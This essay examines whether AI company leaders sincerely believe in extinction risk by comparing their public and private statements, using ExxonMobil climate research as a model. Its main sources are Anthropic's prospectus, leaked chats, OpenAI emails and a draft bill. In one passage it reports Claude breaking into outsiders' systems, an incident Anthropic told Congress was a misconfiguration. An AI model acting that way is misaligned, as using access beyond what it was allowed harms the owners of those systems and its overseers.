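If the leaders of an AI company had invented the danger of extinction to help their business, they would want customers, investors and lawmakers to hear about it, but they would have no reason to repeat the claim among themselves. Outsiders can therefore test whether the leaders are sincere by comparing what they tell different audiences, even if nobody has given up money for the belief.

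### What the marketing claim predicts

Critics who describe AI companies' warnings as marketing have a better case than their opponents usually admit. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle some work emails. He argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that a technology capable of causing extinction fits that description. On this view, a frightening forecast helps to justify a trillion-dollar valuation.

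Warnings may also hold back competitors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the largest AI companies could block smaller rivals by presenting themselves as the safest bet, according to Hindustan Times. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reports in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. He meant that Anthropic scares governments into writing rules that suit it.

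Leaders who invented the danger should sound less alarmed in private than in public, while leaders who believe in it but don't want to look like cranks should sound more alarmed.

| Audience | Leaders invented the danger | Leaders believe in it and say so | Leaders believe in it but fear looking alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Alarm | Alarm | Calm |
| Share buyers, under legal liability | Alarm where it helps to sell shares | Alarm | As little alarm as the lawyers allow |
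| One another, in private | Calm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Lawmakers with a bill to write | Alarm, and rules that hurt rivals | Alarm, and rules that restrain their own company too | Calm, and modest rules |

Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. He said that executives choose sensible words for the press and express fear in private, which places them in the last column. Serazio doesn't claim that the warnings are insincere, so a private memo expressing dread would not refute him.

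### How researchers did this for ExxonMobil

An oil company has the opposite motive, because it gains if people doubt that its product is dangerous. In 2015 journalists published internal documents suggesting that Exxon's scientists had understood global warming decades earlier. The company accused the journalists of selecting convenient passages and invited the public to read the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard, did so for *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (2017).

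They collected 187 documents: 32 internal documents, 72 peer-reviewed papers, 47 other publications and 36 editorial-style advertisements from the New York Times. They coded each document by whether its writers acknowledged that global warming was real and caused by humans, doubted it, did both, or took no position. They also coded how serious the writers thought the problem was and whether they thought it was solvable.

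Supran and Oreskes found that ExxonMobil and its predecessors acknowledged human-caused warming in 83% of their peer-reviewed papers and 80% of their internal documents, but in only 12% of their advertisements, and expressed doubt in 81% of the advertisements. ExxonMobil objected that Mobil had paid for many of the advertisements before it merged with Exxon in 1999, while most of the early research was Exxon's. The objection was reasonable, since two companies can disagree without either being a hypocrite. In 2020, Supran and Oreskes replied with an analysis that included more documents and treated the companies separately, and still concluded that each had misled the public.

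A gap between private and public statements doesn't show which of them was right. Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Oreskes addressed this in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They took every known temperature projection that the company's scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 and compared it with the warming that followed. They scored each one roughly like this:

skill = 1 − (size of the error in the projected warming ÷ observed warming)

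If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a projection of 0.15°C would score 75% and a projection of no warming would score zero. ExxonMobil's projections averaged about 72%, while those that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. In 2000, ExxonMobil ran an advertisement under the headline "Unsettled Science".

AI companies make private forecasts about the next year or two, such as how long a task their next model will manage without help. A researcher with access could score these forecasts against what happened, which nobody can do for a forecast of human extinction. The researcher could also check whether the company's leaders gave the public the same forecasts.

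The same researcher should also study companies whose leaders express little concern about AI risk. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, has called the fears of frontier AI companies a "distraction", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*. If Nvidia's engineers were privately forecasting a loss of control and he knew it, his position would be much like ExxonMobil's. If their internal papers never mentioned the subject, that would suggest he is sincere.

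### What Anthropic told people who might buy its shares

For years Anthropic could talk about extinction without much legal risk. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September that this was about to change, because the company would have to describe the danger in a share prospectus that its officers and directors sign. In the prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers did not build and operate them with enough safeguards (KSAT, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026).

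Most news reports mentioned how many pages Anthropic had devoted to risk. KSAT gives the figures for the published version of Anthropic's prospectus. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) gives those for a draft that leaked in September and for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI.

| Prospectus | Pages on risk | Pages counted | Share |
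|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, leaked draft | About 80 | 261 | 31% |
| Anthropic, published version | 93 | 335 | 28% |
| SpaceX | About 38 | 277 | 14% |

The draft is the fairer comparison with SpaceX, because Wang and Soni counted only the main body of each document. Either way, Anthropic gave about twice as large a share of its pages to risk. But those pages also cover the loss of key staff, the shortage of computing power and local opposition to data centres, so a company could double the length of its risk section without adding anything about extinction.

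Zvi has read the relevant parts of Anthropic's prospectus closely, and he thinks the company plays down the danger. In his review, he complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering matter. The Greek news site Newsbeast, relaying a report by Politico, describes a passage in which Anthropic attributes the warning to researchers and policymakers. That attribution is odd, because Anthropic's own head of alignment science had just put the chance of extinction above 10%. The phrase "could pose" is compatible with any probability from one in a million to 50%.

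Securities law gives companies a reason to include such a passage whatever they believe. Investors who lose money can sue if a prospectus left out an important risk, but have little to complain about if it listed too many. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) notes that companies often use these sections to prevent shareholder lawsuits. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, says that sprawling lists of risks are common. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), called the prospectus "a fair example of the genre", though more extreme than most.

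The objection is mostly right, though it doesn't explain why other companies had not included such a warning. In 2023, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, signed a public statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, according to Observer, Google's parent company told investors that AI would "present ethical issues and may have broad effects on society". Google also sells many things besides AI, so its lawyers may have seen less need to go further. Anthropic's lawyers would have been foolish to leave the subject out, because an employee's post on X saying that AI could kill all humans had 40 million views.

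Suppose a company whose leaders believe in the danger would include the warning 95% of the time. Suppose also that a company whose leaders don't believe in it, but whose staff had been in the news for warning about it, would include the warning 80% of the time. Seeing the warning then multiplies the odds that the leaders believe in the danger by only about 1.2.

The tone of the warning is slightly more informative than the warning itself. A prospectus would be the obvious place to use fear of extinction to sell shares. Anthropic's founders name loss of control in their opening letter, but only as one of four kinds of risk, beside misuse, economic disruption and abuse by authoritarian governments, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). The company mainly advertises its own responsibility, telling investors that safe and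 reliable AI is something "the market will reward". This is evidence against the version of the marketing claim in which fear itself raises the share price, but not against the version in which fear makes a careful company look worth paying for.

Some less quotable passages suggest that Anthropic has thought about very large disasters in practical terms. In one, quoted by CBS News, the company admits that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In another, reported by Newsbeast, it lists its public positions on safety as a business risk because they could lead to investigations, lost government contracts and trouble over staff visas. The lawyers' habit of listing everything applies here too, but this worry had a precedent. Freedom Bunker reports that after Anthropic refused the military's terms in February, the president told federal agencies to stop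 using its models.

### What people wrote in private

After Coxon resigned, New York Times reporters saw messages in an Anthropic company chat. According to The Straits Times, one employee wrote that Coxon's posts were "what we’ve all been saying" and that the only difference was that the public could now hear it. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the posts in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Six of the dozen employees who spoke to the reporters said workers were urging top executives to pause.

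The messages are good evidence that some staff are as worried in private as Hubinger is in public, because people who had made up a danger for customers would not hold secret dinners about it. But the marketing claim is about the people who decide what the company says, and nobody has identified the people who wrote the messages as executives. A cynical chief executive could hire a thousand sincere people through interviews that reward concern about AI, and those employees would write the same kind of messages.

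The messages also date from the week when everyone at Anthropic was talking about Coxon. Older evidence would be better because it could not be a reaction to him. Willison quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic in 2023 and found that dread was a dominant theme. Roose compared himself to a food writer sent to a trendy restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Anthropic was small then and years away from a stock-market listing, but it already sold Claude, and the staff knew they were talking to a reporter.

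Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he helped to found, made public emails from before the company had anything to sell. In May 2015, half a year before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. A month later he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be a "first-class requirement". His public statements at the time were, if anything, more alarming. In February 2015 he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity.

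The email is evidence against the view that Altman made up the fear to sell ChatGPT, which appeared more than seven years later. Together with the record of Dario Amodei's 2013 discussion with Yudkowsky, it shows that the people who now head two leading AI companies were discussing the danger before they had a product. The email also contains the argument that someone will build the technology anyway, so it had better be us. Altman can't have adopted that argument to protect his shares in OpenAI, which didn't exist yet, but it did suit his interest in starting an AI company.

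Altman's private email may also have been a sales pitch, since Musk was rich and famously afraid of AI. Musk had compared it to summoning a demon the year before, and in his lawsuit he claimed that Altman had won his money and help by echoing his fears back to him. The February blog post makes it less likely that the email was a pitch, but Altman could have expected Musk to read that post as well.

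Later emails do show a gap between what OpenAI's founders said publicly and privately about openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, and gave recruitment as a reason. Musk replied "Yup". The public had taken the name "OpenAI" as a promise to share the science. Comparing public and private statements can therefore reveal when OpenAI's founders were saying one thing for effect and planning another, which makes it more significant that the released emails show no such gap about the danger of AI.

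The founders also worried about one another. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that his proposed structure could make him the dictator. That same year, in private notes that the court unsealed in 2026, Brockman asked himself what would get him to a billion dollars. I think these motives are compatible, since a person can fear what a machine might do and still want to be rich.

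### Calls for regulation and positions on bills

Calling for regulation in general is easy because it doesn't commit the speaker to any particular rule. A speaker's position on a bill is more revealing because bills have thresholds, penalties and exemptions.

In September 2025 Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, a California bill that would make large developers publish safety policies, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* records Amodei's later statement that Anthropic argued for a stronger version and that supporting the bill was politically perilous at the time. Sincere worry explains this support well, but Anthropic already published a safety policy, so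 the bill would require fewer changes from it than from a rival that didn't.

A year later, Anthropic privately gave a few congressional offices a draft federal bill, and someone leaked it to the press. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises the bill, which readers can compare with what the company and Amodei had said publicly in the preceding months.

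| Subject | Public position in 2026 | Private draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority | Would override certain state laws, including some of California's |
| Blocking dangerous models | Government should have the power to block releases | A federal judge could block a model at the Commerce Department's request; no other agency could suspend it |
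| Outside evaluation | Independent evaluators should work inside AI companies | Independent evaluators would review companies periodically, and could take payment from them if it didn't depend on the result |

The first row looks worst for Anthropic. It is a contradiction only if the draft doesn't count as a strong federal law, and Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks it plainly doesn't. He suspects that Anthropic's policy team fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft left out some things the company wants in law, and that the company would rewrite the part on state laws to give states a larger role. Zvi quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand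 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

The threshold for blocking a model is harder to reconcile with a belief in existential risk. A judge could block a model only if there was a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that it would do over $1 billion of damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Mother Jones, in *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), objects that a model likely to kill only a few people would stay on the market. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears should object to the word "imminent", because a judge could easily decide that a new model posed no imminent risk even if it added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of extinction within ten years.

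Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI suggested an innocent reason for the weak powers. Even someone who takes safety seriously, he pointed out, might not want to give emergency powers to a president who dislikes a particular AI company. Anthropic has reason to consider this because, according to CNA, the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock still considers the draft weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill from the summer, though he thinks it does better on auditors' access to information.

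The draft is weak evidence for Sacks's charge. The framework behind it covers only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, as Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A company trying to drive out small rivals would be unlikely to exempt them. Anthropic would gain from replacing differing state laws with one lenient federal standard, but so would OpenAI and Google. Any self-interest in the draft is the ordinary interest of a large company in having few and predictable rules.

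Some critics accuse Anthropic of understating AI risk to lawmakers. *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* claims that Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets officials. Samin offers no record of these meetings and tells readers to ask the officials. Zvi reproduces a better-documented complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of AI companies, about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. In it, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the model had misaligned goals. The company later walked back the letter, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

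*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays another accusation, that Clark made a clearly false claim about New York's RAISE Act harming small companies. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so the accusation seems to have merit. Whatever Clark's reasons, exaggerating the burden of a safety bill is not what one would expect from an executive who exaggerates danger to get such bills passed.

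OpenAI's positions have changed more. In May 2023 Altman asked the Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. In March 2025 the company asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws, and that May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety rules, according to The Straits Times.

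These shifts follow the political mood in Washington more closely than any change in what Altman had said about the danger. That suggests opportunism about policy, but not necessarily insincerity about the risk, since a person can think a technology might kill everyone and still not trust Congress to license it. Even so, polls are a better guide than his blog to what OpenAI will support next year.

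### Limits of comparing statements

People who disclose internal documents choose which ones the public reads. The employee who showed the New York Times the company chat presumably picked some of the more striking messages, and Musk and OpenAI each released emails that helped their side. The emails about danger are slightly more reliable evidence than the rest, because the two sides were mainly fighting over whether OpenAI could become a business, and neither needed to prove that its founders had feared extinction.

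A court or regulator with access to a company's archive could avoid the problem. It could draw 500 messages about AI risk at random from the year before Coxon resigned, remove the names and anything that gave away the audience, and mix them with public statements by the same people. Coders could then rate how alarmed each writer was. The marketing claim would be much better supported if executives were rated less alarmed in private than in public, while Coxon would be right about them if they were rated more alarmed.

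Even a random sample of private documents would be imperfect evidence of what staff believe, since people don't always speak freely in private. Staff who hear about the mission every fortnight may repeat it to colleagues out of habit, or because sceptics don't get promoted. Executives have also seen a court unseal their rivals' emails, and have probably become more careful about what they write. The most trustworthy private documents are probably those in which a false statement would hurt the writer, such as a forecast that the company uses to set its own budget.

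An organisation can also tell every audience the same thing and be wrong. A charity that tells its donors, lawmakers and staff that AI will probably kill everyone would pass every test in this section even if AI were harmless.
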